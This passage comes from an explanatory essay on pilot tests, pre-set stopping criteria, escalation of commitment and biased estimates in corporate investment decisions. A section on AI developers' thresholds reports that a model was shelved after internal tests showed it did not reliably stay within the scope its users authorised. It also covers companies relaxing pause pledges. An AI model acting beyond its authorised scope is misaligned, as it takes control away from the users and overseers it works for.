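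In the first trial, the training led firms to radically change their product or target customers more often. This effect did not appear in any of the three later trials. In the combined data, trained firms were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one such change and 3.7 percentage points less likely to make more than two.

Both groups learned to collect evidence, so the trials compare testing explicit hypotheses with gathering feedback more freely, not with doing no testing. For the plant, this supports writing down, before the pilot starts, what the leaders' theory predicts. It is less certain that the results carry over to a board, because a founder can often test an idea with a few advertisements and abandon it without having to justify $3m of spending.

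### When a trial costs more than its budget

An informative pilot can still be a mistake, and its most common hidden drawback is delay. If money loses 10% of its value for each year of delay, a pilot that holds up the plant by more than about five months loses the $1m advantage it has on the leaders' estimate. On the model's estimate, the pilot would still be worth about $2.5m after a full year's delay. Leaders who object to a slow pilot may therefore be reasoning correctly from their own estimate. The company can sometimes shorten the delay by doing the detailed design work during the pilot.

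A pilot also reveals the company's plans to competitors. Suppose a rival notices it and enters the market, which reduces the return on success from $100m to $90m. The pilot is then worth $16.2m on the leaders' estimate, less than the $20m from building at once before the rival can react. On the model's estimate, it is worth only $0.6m.

When a company's decision affects nobody else, free information can't hurt it, because it can always ignore what it learns. This is no longer guaranteed when other people respond to what the company knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proves that almost any strategic game can be changed so that a player has more information but ends up worse off. A company might avoid the problem by testing in a distant region or under another brand, but a test that rivals can't see may not show how they would respond to the full plant.

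Other pilots can do irreversible harm. A smaller trial does less harm only if the harm depends on the trial's size. A small plot of a new crop can spread its seeds well beyond the plot, and a new customer database can leak everyone's records while only one branch is using it. If the plant's pilot had a 5% chance of causing $60m of damage, its expected cost would rise by $3m. That would cancel the pilot's entire net value on the model's estimate, and make building at once the better choice on the leaders' estimate. But the full plant may carry the same danger. Building at once wouldn't avoid it then, and the company should look for safer evidence, such as laboratory tests or the records of similar plants.

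### Why good pilots disappoint at full scale

Some effects appear only when an initiative reaches its full size. A company can sell 2,000 units from a small production line without affecting the market price, but it may have to cut its price to sell the 100,000 a year that a full plant makes. If this reduces the profit per unit from $200 to $150, the return on success falls to $75m and the break-even probability rises to 53%. The model's estimate after a good result from the strong pilot is also 53%, so the expected gain from building disappears. Running the pilot longer wouldn't reveal this problem, but it might show up if the pilot supplied one isolated region with as many units per customer as the full plant would supply to the whole market.

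The people running the pilot can also be better than those who will run the full version. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues (2018) found that hiring extra teachers on short contracts raised pupils' test scores when a charity ran the programme, but not when the government did. A company usually puts its most capable people on a pilot, especially if senior managers are watching.

Suppose such a team would get a good result in 95% of cases where the full plant would succeed and in 65% of cases where it would fail. A good result would raise the model's estimate only to 39%, which is too low to justify building. A bad result would be more informative than before and would lower the leaders' estimate to 18%, because if the best people can't make it work, ordinary staff probably can't either. To make a good result equally convincing, the company should use the kind of staff, suppliers and budget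 that the full plant would have. The leaders plan to give the plant their best engineers, so using them in the pilot is fair if they will stay for the full project. A sponsor may also have an incentive to rig the pilot.

Effects can be much smaller in large trials than in small ones. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares trials of nudges, which are small changes, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that encourage people to do something without forcing or paying them. In trials published in academic journals, nudges increased the share of people taking the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American government teams, covering 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points.

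The two sets of trials tested different nudges, so their results don't show that a nudge loses five-sixths of its effect when a government adopts it. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. According to an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), the typical group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government ones. A small trial can easily overestimate or underestimate an effect by several points. If researchers mostly publish the trials that seem to have worked, the published average will be too high even if every trial was run honestly.

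A company that runs many pilots can make the same mistake. Suppose it tests five plans that would all fail at full scale, using pilots as accurate as the strong one. Each has a 30% chance of a good result, so the chance that at least one looks promising is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

The board should see the results of all five pilots. If it hears only about the most successful one, it will probably mistake luck for a good plan. Before relying on that result, the company could also repeat the pilot with a different team in a different place, if the extra information is worth the cost.

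People who have worked at full scale may be better at allowing for this. DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners who had not seen the results to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure, but the median among people who ran nudges for a living was 1.95 points. For the plant, the company could show the pilot's results to managers who have run full-sized plants and ask how much of the improvement they would expect to keep.

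## How should the criteria for continuing or stopping be fixed in advance?

Suppose the company runs its $3m pilot, the small production line opens three weeks late, and sales are slightly lower than the leaders hoped. Supporters of the plant can call this a promising start, and opponents can call it a failure. The company can avoid that argument by setting a stopping criterion, a result written down in advance that ends or pauses the initiative if it occurs. It needs one mainly because people often find it hard to stop a project they have started.

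### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10m, while others read that a colleague had already chosen. All then saw five years of results and divided another $20m between the divisions. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it go badly gave an average of about $13m to the division that got the first $10m, compared with $8m to $9.5m in the other groups.

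Later researchers have had trouble repeating this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) ran the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found that responsibility for the first choice made no difference. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues tested 400 people online in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025). After bad results, people gave $8.4m to a division they had chosen themselves and $7.0m to one a colleague had chosen. After good results, they gave $11.5m and $9.0m. People favoured the division they had chosen, but gave it less when it did badly. Some of that favouritism may be sensible, since they had reasons for their choice, while people who read about a colleague's choice might have preferred the other division.

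*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of what makes people escalate their commitment to a failing course of action. The proposed causes include wanting to justify past decisions and wanting to look good to others. The meta-analysis came before both replications, so it is a better guide to the possible causes than to their strength.

Leaders may also have a social reason to persist. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 participants, which found that people who escalate their commitment to a failing course of action are trusted more and are in fact more trustworthy. A chief executive who abandons a plant may therefore lose some of the trust of employees and partners. If the board agreed beforehand on a criterion for stopping, the chief executive can stop without seeming to break a promise.

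Evidence from real investments is stronger. In *Throwing good money after bad*, Guler (2007) examined American venture capital between 1989 and 2004. Firms became less likely to stop funding a company the more rounds they had joined, even though expected returns were falling. The investors were experienced and had their own profits at stake. Guler suggests that office politics and pressure from co-investors may have kept them from stopping.

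Devigne, Manigart and Wright, in *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making*, found the same pattern in 684 European technology companies, but only among investors from the company's own country. When domestic investors stayed in after a co-investor left, the investment ended unsuccessfully 50.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for foreign investors working from abroad and 30.0% for those with a local branch. Devigne and colleagues think that foreign investors are less attached to the entrepreneurs, and that investment committees with distant members protect the branches. These percentages don't adjust for foreign investors' much greater experience, but the main analysis does.

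Neither study shows that any particular round was a mistake. Another investment can still be worth making when the chance of success is falling, if the amount invested is small compared with what success would return.

### When continuing is the right decision

Money that the company has already spent should not affect its decision, because it is gone whether the project continues or stops. Suppose the company has spent $25m of the $40m on the plant when a large customer drops out and the chance of success falls to 20%. Nobody would start a $40m plant at those odds. But finishing costs only another $15m and returns $20m on average, so the company is $5m better off if it finishes. In general,

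break-even probability = (cost still to come + money recovered by stopping) / return on success

Here the break-even probability is 15/100, or 15%. If the company could sell the half-built plant for $8m, the break-even probability would be 23%, and it should stop. It should also stop if overruns raised the remaining cost to $30m, because the break-even probability would then be at least 30%. Northcraft (1986) points out that when most of a project's costs come at the start, small expenditures near the end often bring large returns, even if the project never earns back its full cost.

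A criterion for continuing or stopping is most useful early on, because the break-even probability falls as the company spends money. If the company can recover nothing by stopping, that probability is 40% before construction, 30% after $10m of spending and only 5% after $35m, when even a plant with poor prospects is worth finishing. The $3m spent on the pilot can't be recovered either, so after the pilot the plant still needs a 40% chance of success, rather than the 43% it would need if the pilot's cost were counted.

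In real projects, escalation is often hard to tell from a reasonable decision to continue. Schultze (2012) explains that researchers usually can't define the correct amount to reinvest, so they compare people who made the original decision with people who didn't. A company can do something similar by asking an executive from another division whether they would pay the remaining cost for the remaining prospects.

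### Writing the criterion for the pilot

Deciding in advance when to think again seems to help. In three experiments, one using a standard escalation task and two based on poker, Doerflinger (2017) found that people who planned to deliberate at a specific critical moment were less likely to stick with a failing course. A complete criterion also specifies what happens at that moment. For the plant's pilot, it might look like this:

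| Part | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Measure | Units that outside customers have paid for at the planned price and not returned |
| Threshold | 1,800 units |
| Date | 31 August, five months after the line is due to open, even if it opens late |
| Who reads the result | The finance controller of another division, who reports it to the whole board that day |
| What follows | At 1,800 or more, the company builds the plant. Below 1,800, it ends the project and reassigns the team within 30 days |
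| What may justify a change | An outside event that closes the line for more than two weeks, or a change of more than 10% in the market price. Two directors with no stake in the plant must approve the change before seeing any sales figures |

The date stays the same even if the line opens late, so every week of delay reduces sales. The measure therefore reflects both construction and demand, the two parts of the original disagreement.

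The threshold comes from the break-even probability. Suppose that, judging by similar pilots, the line would sell an average of 2,050 units if the full plant would succeed and 1,640 if it would fail, with a standard deviation of 300 in both cases. If sales follow a bell curve in each case, the chance of selling at least 1,800 units is about 80% if the plant would succeed and about 30% if it would fail. These are the rates given earlier for a strong pilot.

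The leadership team's estimate before the pilot was 45.5%, or odds of 0.83. The break-even odds are 0.67, so the company should build as long as the likelihood ratio of the sales figure is at least 0.67/0.83, or 0.80. For two bell curves with the same spread, the sales figure with a given ratio is

midpoint + (standard deviation² / gap between the averages) × ln(ratio)

The midpoint is 1,845 and the gap is 410, which gives

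1,845 + (300² / 410) × ln(0.80) ≈ 1,796

or about 1,800 units. Someone who starts from the model's 30% would require about 1,940 units, while someone who starts from the leaders' 60% would accept about 1,670. If sales fall between those two figures, which would happen in roughly 26% to 31% of pilots, the two sides will still disagree about building. They should therefore agree on one threshold before the pilot starts, when neither side knows whom it will favour.

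Whether a criterion is applied can also depend on who reads the result. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, found that closer monitoring and a change of decision maker reduced escalation of commitment in commercial lending. But some lenders avoided downgrading a borrower's risk rating when a downgrade would bring intervention, and then escalated their commitment to that borrower. If the plant's project manager counts the sales, someone with a lot to lose can prevent the criterion from applying. Committees do not fully solve this problem. Guler warns that safeguards against individual bias can create political pressures of their own.

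### Why repeated looks produce false successes

Under the criterion, the controller counts sales once, on 31 August. Checking every month and approving the plant as soon as the figures look good would make a lucky result much more likely to count as a success.

In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how much repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive. When no effect exists, a single test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. If researchers test the growing data twice and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 8%. It is about 14% with five tests and about 19% with ten. Five independent tests would give 23%, but each repeated test includes the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

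The effect on the pilot is larger because its criterion is less strict. Suppose monthly sales vary independently, and the company checks them each month and approves the plant the first time they are on pace for 1,800. A plant that would fail then passes 61% of the time instead of 30%, and a plant that would succeed passes 92% of the time instead of 80%. The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 2.67 to about 1.5, so a pass raises the model's estimated chance of success only from 30% to 39%. Checking monthly therefore makes the strong pilot as uninformative as the weak one, which wasn't worth running.

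The company can look at the results as often as it likes if it uses Bayes' rule to update on the actual sales figures, not just on whether the pilot passed, and if its assumptions about sales are right. Selling 360 units in the first month is exactly on pace for 1,800 over five months, but it would move the team's estimate only from 45.5% to about 44.5%, so it would be a mistake to treat it as equivalent to being on pace after all five.

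Sequential boundaries let researchers check results early while keeping the overall chance of a false success at 5%. They do this by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. The table shows two well-known versions for five equally spaced looks, by Stuart Pocock (1977) and by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming (1979). Each figure is the p-value below which researchers may stop and declare an effect.

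| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early but requires stronger evidence at the final test. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary almost rules out stopping at the first look, but its final threshold is nearly the same as an ordinary test's. O'Brien–Fleming seems the better choice for a plant, because building it too soon is expensive and waiting four more months usually isn't.

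Stopping early for bad results, by contrast, cannot increase the chance of approving a plant that would fail, but it can end a pilot that would have recovered. If the line has sold only 100 units by the end of June, the company may reasonably accept that risk to save the rest of the pilot's budget.

### What monitoring boards do

Large clinical trials often have an independent data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. The board sees the results for each treatment while the trial is running, but the researchers and the company paying for it normally don't. The board compares the data with boundaries set beforehand and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

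At three early checks of the data in the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that began in the 1960s, men taking the drug clofibrate had a lower death rate than men taking a placebo, and the difference was significant at the usual 5% level. The monitors let the trial continue, and by the end the two death rates were almost identical.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that experienced doctors already gave to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats because they expected the drugs to save lives. In 1989 the trial stopped giving patients two of the drugs, on its board's recommendation. By then, 7.7% of the patients taking them had died, compared with 3.0% of those on a placebo. Without a comparison group, each death would have looked like the result of a weak heart.

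A company could copy this by having two people from outside the project check the monthly sales and report to the leaders before 31 August only if sales cross a boundary. It would be hard to keep the figures from the leaders, since their own sales staff know them, but the leaders can still agree not to base their decision on them.

Monitoring boards usually treat their stopping boundaries as guidance. A board may let a trial continue after the main result crosses a boundary if, for example, it needs more evidence about side effects. The boards therefore combine a rule with the judgement of people who gain nothing from a particular outcome.

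### When a fixed rule gives the wrong answer

A fixed rule protects a decision from pressure, but it can't account for events the company didn't foresee. Suppose a competitor closes during the pilot and prices rise, so that a successful plant would return $130m instead of $100m. The break-even probability falls to 31%, and the threshold should fall to about 1,700 units. If the pilot sells 1,750 and the company holds to 1,800, it will reject a plant worth almost $6m.

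The company should fix the formula for the threshold as well as the number, so that it can recalculate the threshold when the market price changes without reopening the argument about what counts as a good result. It must apply the formula whether the new price raises or lowers the threshold. If lower prices cut the return to $80m, the threshold rises to about 1,885 units, but the plant's supporters are unlikely to point this out.

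People can also meet a target without achieving what it stands for. A manager might reach 1,800 units by promising customers a discount on next year's orders, much as the lenders avoided intervention by leaving risk ratings unchanged. Defining a sale precisely prevents some of this, though a sponsor may find other ways to manipulate the figures.

Leaders' recent experience may influence whether they continue or stop a project. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that an earlier mistake affects later escalation differently depending on whether it involved persisting with a failing project or abandoning a promising one. A criterion written before the pilot doesn't depend on which mistake the managers made most recently, although discretion would deal with unforeseen events better if leaders used it consistently.

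For the plant, a reasonable compromise is to make stopping the default below 1,800 units and require anyone who wants an exception to prove their case to someone with no stake in it. The company should also count its exceptions. If it has granted them to seven of its last eight failing projects, the criteria are having little effect.

### AI developers and their thresholds

The companies that train the most capable AI models have written their own stopping criteria while competing intensely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability in areas such as cybersecurity. Under its April 2025 version, a model at the "High" level needed adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified sufficient safeguards. OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable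 safeguards, as long as it publicly acknowledged doing so.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later, on 3 September, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to restrict the release, not cancel it. A framework based on safeguards allows this, but it leaves the company that profits from the release to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

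OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release the model publicly in October because it had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised in internal tests. The 2025 capability levels described what a model could do, not whether it kept to its instructions. If no newer rule covered this, OpenAI's managers used their discretion to stop a release that the written thresholds would not have blocked. To turn that decision into a criterion, OpenAI would have to state how often a model may exceed its authorised scope, and in which tests.

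In February 2026, Anthropic removed a stopping criterion it had set in advance, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that commitments by one company made little sense while its competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raises the alarm. Similarly, NASA officials accepted a little more O-ring damage after each safe flight.

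Kaplan's argument has some force, because a pause by one company reduces the overall risk less if others continue. But a leading AI company nearly always has close competitors, so an exception for competition applies in most of the situations where the pledge would have mattered.

Both companies have since paused some work anyway. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September and said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. These pauses suggest that companies sometimes stop without a binding pledge, although they followed security incidents and the completed ones lasted only weeks. OpenAI's condition for resuming also lacks most of what a criterion needs, including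 a measure, a threshold and someone independent to interpret the result.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial solution, which is to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The evaluators could do much of what a monitoring board does if they see test results before a release and have written criteria to apply. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for external auditors. The accord has no legal force, so a company can still abandon it when stopping becomes expensive.

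## How do incentives distort the estimate and the judgement?

People who estimate a project's chance of success often gain or lose from the decision that follows. A sponsor is someone who proposes an initiative and gains if the organisation approves it. For example, a division head who proposes the $40m plant gets a larger budget and perhaps a promotion if the board approves it, and may have changed jobs before anyone knows whether the plant works. The board usually knows less about the plant than the sponsor does.

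The sponsor can also influence the model. If the sponsor supplies an optimistic construction schedule that raises the modelled chance of opening on time from 50% to 67%, the model's estimate of success rises from 30% to 40% and the plant breaks even. The board may then mistake the sponsor's optimism for independent support. Estimates from language models are easier to influence. Suppose rewording a proposal moves a chatbot's estimate randomly around 30%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A sponsor who tries ten versions and submits the one with the highest estimate will get about 42% on average.

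### What a board can learn from a biased report

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it is free to send, commits nobody to anything and can't be verified. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a well-informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose the board must choose the plant's capacity. The best capacity for the company is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100,000 units a year. The sponsor knows the exact figure but always wants 5,000 units more. If the board believed any exact figure the sponsor reported, the sponsor would overstate the best capacity by 5,000. The board would expect this and subtract 5,000, the sponsor would add still more, and the board could no longer learn the best capacity from an exact figure.

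The sponsor can still credibly report "small", "medium" or "large". In the most informative stable outcome, "small" means below about 13,300 units, "medium" means 13,300 to 46,700, and "large" means more than 46,700. The board builds capacity equal to the midpoint of the reported range, which is 6,700, 30,000 or 73,300 units. A sponsor who knows that the best capacity is 10,000 would like 15,000, but still does better by honestly reporting "small", because 6,700 is closer to 15,000 than the 30,000 that "medium" would produce.

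The table shows what happens as the sponsor's interests move further from the company's. The typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between the capacity built and the best capacity for the company.

| Extra units the sponsor wants | Ranges the sponsor can credibly report | Typical error if the board decides | Typical error if the sponsor decides | Typical error if the sponsor decides below the best cap |
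|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 | 12,600 | 5,000 | 4,800 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 17,600 | 10,000 | 9,300 |
| 25,000 | 1 | 28,900 | 25,000 | 20,400 |
| 35,000 | 1 | 28,900 | 35,000 | 25,600 |

Once the sponsor wants at least 25,000 extra units, the only range left covers every possibility, so the board learns nothing from the report.

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which a worker knew which of three projects was best and a manager didn't. Their interests agreed in three situations and conflicted in a fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they conflicted, but their messages were still more informative than standard theory predicts. This may be because a few managers took messages at face value, which gave even calculating workers a reason to keep the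 messages meaningful.

### When the sponsor should decide

In the table, the board does better to let the sponsor choose the capacity than to ask for a report, as long as the sponsor wants fewer than about 28,900 extra units. The sponsor's choice is off by the amount of their bias, but it uses everything they know, whereas the board would have to work from a vague report. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) proves more generally that delegation is better than communication if the conflict of interest is small relative to the board's uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a right of veto usually leaves the board worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

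Delegation can be limited. The economist Bengt Holmström, in work from 1977 and 1984, analysed it as a choice of which decisions to permit. In the example, a sponsor who wants 35,000 extra units should be free to choose any capacity up to 65,000. The cap prevents the largest excesses while still using the sponsor's knowledge when a small plant is best. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that permitting a single continuous range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Many companies similarly let managers spend up to a fixed amount without asking.

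In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment, managers who delegated imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. But the likelihood of conflict had no clear relationship with whether managers delegated at all, and many preferred to make the decision themselves after listening to advice.

#### Approving or rejecting a single plant

When the only choice is whether to build the plant, the sponsor can convey less information, but the comparison with delegation also changes. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) analyses this case. In a simplified version of the model, the plant's chance of success is equally likely to be 5%, 25% or 60%, and only the sponsor knows which. The average is 30%, so a board with no other information would reject the plant.

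The board wants to build only plants with a 60% chance of success, but the sponsor also recommends those with a 25% chance. The recommended plants then have an average chance of success of 42.5%. This is above the 40% needed to break even, so the board should follow the recommendation, even though it knows that half of the recommended plants are bad investments. Letting the sponsor decide would give the same result. If the sponsor also recommends plants with a 5% chance, the average falls to 30% and the board should ignore the advice, which means the good plants don't get built either.

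A board with its own information does better to keep the decision. It can reject a plant when its evidence is very unfavourable, accept when it is very favourable, and follow the sponsor's recommendation in between. An independent model can provide such evidence, which is a reason to prevent the sponsor from controlling the model. Requiring both the board and the sponsor to vote for the plant works less well. According to Garfagnini and colleagues, the sponsor then votes yes less carefully, because that vote matters only if the board has also found reasons to accept.

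#### Effort and control

The sponsor in these examples already knows the facts, but usually someone has to work to discover them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board with one afternoon to review forty proposals has formal authority over all of them, but if it has no time to investigate, it will approve most of what managers it broadly trusts recommend, so the managers have the real authority.

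Delegating formal authority gives managers more reason to investigate, because nobody can overrule them afterwards, but they will sometimes choose projects that suit themselves. Delegation therefore makes more sense for decisions that matter a lot to the manager and little to the company, unlike a decision about a $40m plant.

If the board keeps the decision, that can also improve what the sponsor chooses to investigate. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay) shows that an expert with the authority to decide learns which action is best for the expert. An expert who has to persuade someone else may gain by gathering information useful to both. For example, a sponsor who needs the board's approval has a reason to commission a market study that the board would trust.

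### When a more accurate AI makes people less careful

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply Aghion and Tirole's model to AI. An AI finds the organisation's best project with probability E and otherwise finds nothing. A person can also search, and finds a project with probability e that depends on their effort. The person's favourite project is worth a fraction α of the best one to the organisation. If the AI has priority, the organisation's expected payoff, as a share of the maximum, is

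E + (1 − E) × e × α

People search less when the AI is better, because their search matters only when the AI fails. In one of the paper's examples, the person's effort e equals 1 − E, where E is the AI's probability of success. With α = 0.9, an organisation without AI gets 90% of the maximum payoff. Adding an AI that succeeds half the time reduces this to 72.5%, and the AI must succeed more than about 89% of the time to be better than no AI.

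The example depends heavily on assuming that the person always finds a project when there is no AI. If the person has half as much to gain, they find one only half the time without AI, so e = (1 − E)/2. The organisation's payoff then starts at 45%, rises to about 61% with an AI that succeeds half the time, and keeps rising as the AI improves. A more accurate AI is therefore a danger mainly where people would otherwise work hard and well.

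Athey and colleagues find that an organisation may sometimes gain by making an AI less reliable than it could be, or by using one whose recommendations people dislike enough to search harder for alternatives. Giving the person the final decision also increases their effort. It would be strange for a board to deliberately weaken a risk model, since the model also provides a check on the sponsor. A company could instead require leaders to visit customers and record their own evidence before they see the model's estimate.

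*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that, under certain payment schemes, the cost of sustaining human effort can grow rapidly as an AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a reviewer must expect to earn $50 to check an AI's work thoroughly, but is paid only for finding an error. The reward per error has to be $500 if the AI is wrong one time in ten, and $5,000 if it is wrong one time in a hundred.

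To save effort, people may also defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. Suppose a manager would be right 75% of the time and the AI 70%, and being right is worth $100 to the manager. Working independently gains the manager $5 on average, which isn't enough if the manager values the effort saved at $8. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) proposes a bonus for independent decisions. A $4 bonus would make independent work worthwhile here, but a bonus above $8 would encourage even managers who are slightly less accurate than the AI to ignore it.

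### Advisers who allow for the board's response

Someone who knows how a board combines estimates can adjust their own to get the result they want. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what an AI will recommend but doesn't know whether the decision maker will consult it. In the model, the adviser's best response is to shift their recommendation in the opposite direction from the AI's.

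Suppose a sponsor wants the board to settle on 60%, and the board has no view of its own. If the board is certain to average the sponsor's figure with the model's 30%, the sponsor should report 90%. If there is only an even chance that the board will consult the model, the best report is 66%. The board will then settle on 66% without the model or 48% with it, both above break-even.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, in which they adjusted the AI's advice to correct its errors. A simple adjustment made final forecasts more accurate on average than unadjusted advice did. Some error remained, partly because participants gave their own first judgement about a third of the weight. The same technique would work for a dishonest sponsor if the board took the figure at face value. A board that expected exaggeration would discount the figure, which brings back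 the problem of cheap talk.

If a company announces that it will average the sponsor's estimate equally with the model's, sponsors can work out how much to exaggerate. When the model's estimate is 30%, a sponsor who believes 35% needs to report 50% to bring the average up to the 40% break-even point. Recording the sponsor's estimate first makes this harder, but only if the sponsor can't run the model or guess its estimate.

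An algorithm whose preferences differ from its user's can sometimes help the user choose better. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study algorithms that shortlist options for a person. In their example, a driver confuses her best route with her second-best 10% of the time. A navigation app with different preferences shows her only her best and worst routes, so she always chooses correctly. A model that shortlists sites for a plant might help leaders in the same way, but the result doesn't apply to a model that gives a probability for one site.

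### JPMorgan and Lehman

In 2012 a London trading unit of JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2bn on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the unit was exceeding its limit on value-at-risk that January. Value-at-risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on its worst few days. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model that cut the unit's estimate by about half, from $132m to $66m, and this brought the unit back within its limit although it had not sold the risky positions.

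An analyst in the unit had built the new model. JPMorgan's own investigation, also published in 2013, found that staff copied data by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as the analyst had intended. The formula error made the market seem less volatile than it was. The bank's model reviewers had noticed the manual process but approved the model anyway. In May 2012 the bank returned to the old model and restated the unit's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67m to $129m.

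The formula error may have been an honest mistake, and the unit argued that the old model overstated its risk. But the people who could most easily have found the error also benefited from it. If the error had doubled the estimate, they would probably have corrected it within a week.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in September 2008, changed both its risk limits and what it measured. According to the 2010 report by Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, Lehman raised its overall risk limit from $2.3bn to $4.0bn between December 2006 and December 2007, as it moved into commercial property and loans for corporate takeovers. It also exceeded its limits on how much it could put into these businesses, and left some of its riskiest investments out of its stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis. Lehman's managers treated the limits as guidelines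 they could relax for a good opportunity.

Lehman's breaches show that an accurate estimate gives little protection when the people it constrains can change the limit. For the plant, the equivalent would be lowering the required chance of success from 40% to 30% after seeing the model's estimate. Raising a limit can be reasonable when a company has more capital or better opportunities, and the breaches don't prove that Lehman would have survived by keeping to its limits.

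### Low cost forecasts: lies or optimism?

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl argue that cost overruns in transport projects are mostly deliberate, because sponsors understate costs to win approval. Costs exceeded the forecast in nearly nine out of ten of the 258 projects they studied, by an average of 28%, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They reasoned that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters learn, so strategic misrepresentation was a better explanation.

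Kahneman and Lovallo offer a rival explanation, which is that planners are honestly optimistic because they take the inside view. Planners' forecasts may fail to improve because results arrive years later, often after the planners have moved on. If this explanation is right, the errors would be one-sided and persistent even if nobody lied.

Selection can also produce a pattern of cost overruns without lies or optimism, as Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in 2013. Suppose every proposed project really costs $40m, and honest estimates are equally likely to be $30m or $50m. If a government approves only projects with estimates of $40m or less, every approved project will overrun by a third, even though the estimates are right on average across all proposed projects.

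Overruns alone therefore can't reveal a sponsor's motives. The most direct evidence of lying comes from people who worked on the forecasts. The planning researcher Martin Wachs reported in the 1980s that American transport planners and consultants had told him they were pressured to revise forecasts until they supported a project. Interviews like these show that deliberate misrepresentation happens, but not what share of the overruns it causes.

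If planners are honestly optimistic, adding 40% to their estimates, as the British guidance did for rail, corrects much of the error. But a planner who is willing to lie can cancel the increase by lowering the original estimate by 29%. An organisation that can't tell whether its planners are optimistic or lying should have someone else prepare or check the original estimate.

### Analysts who exaggerate risk

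The people responsible for a model can have the opposite incentive, because estimating a lower chance of success than they believe is safer for their careers. If an analyst gives the plant a good chance and it fails, everyone can see the mistake, but if a pessimistic estimate stops a plant that would have succeeded, nobody finds out.

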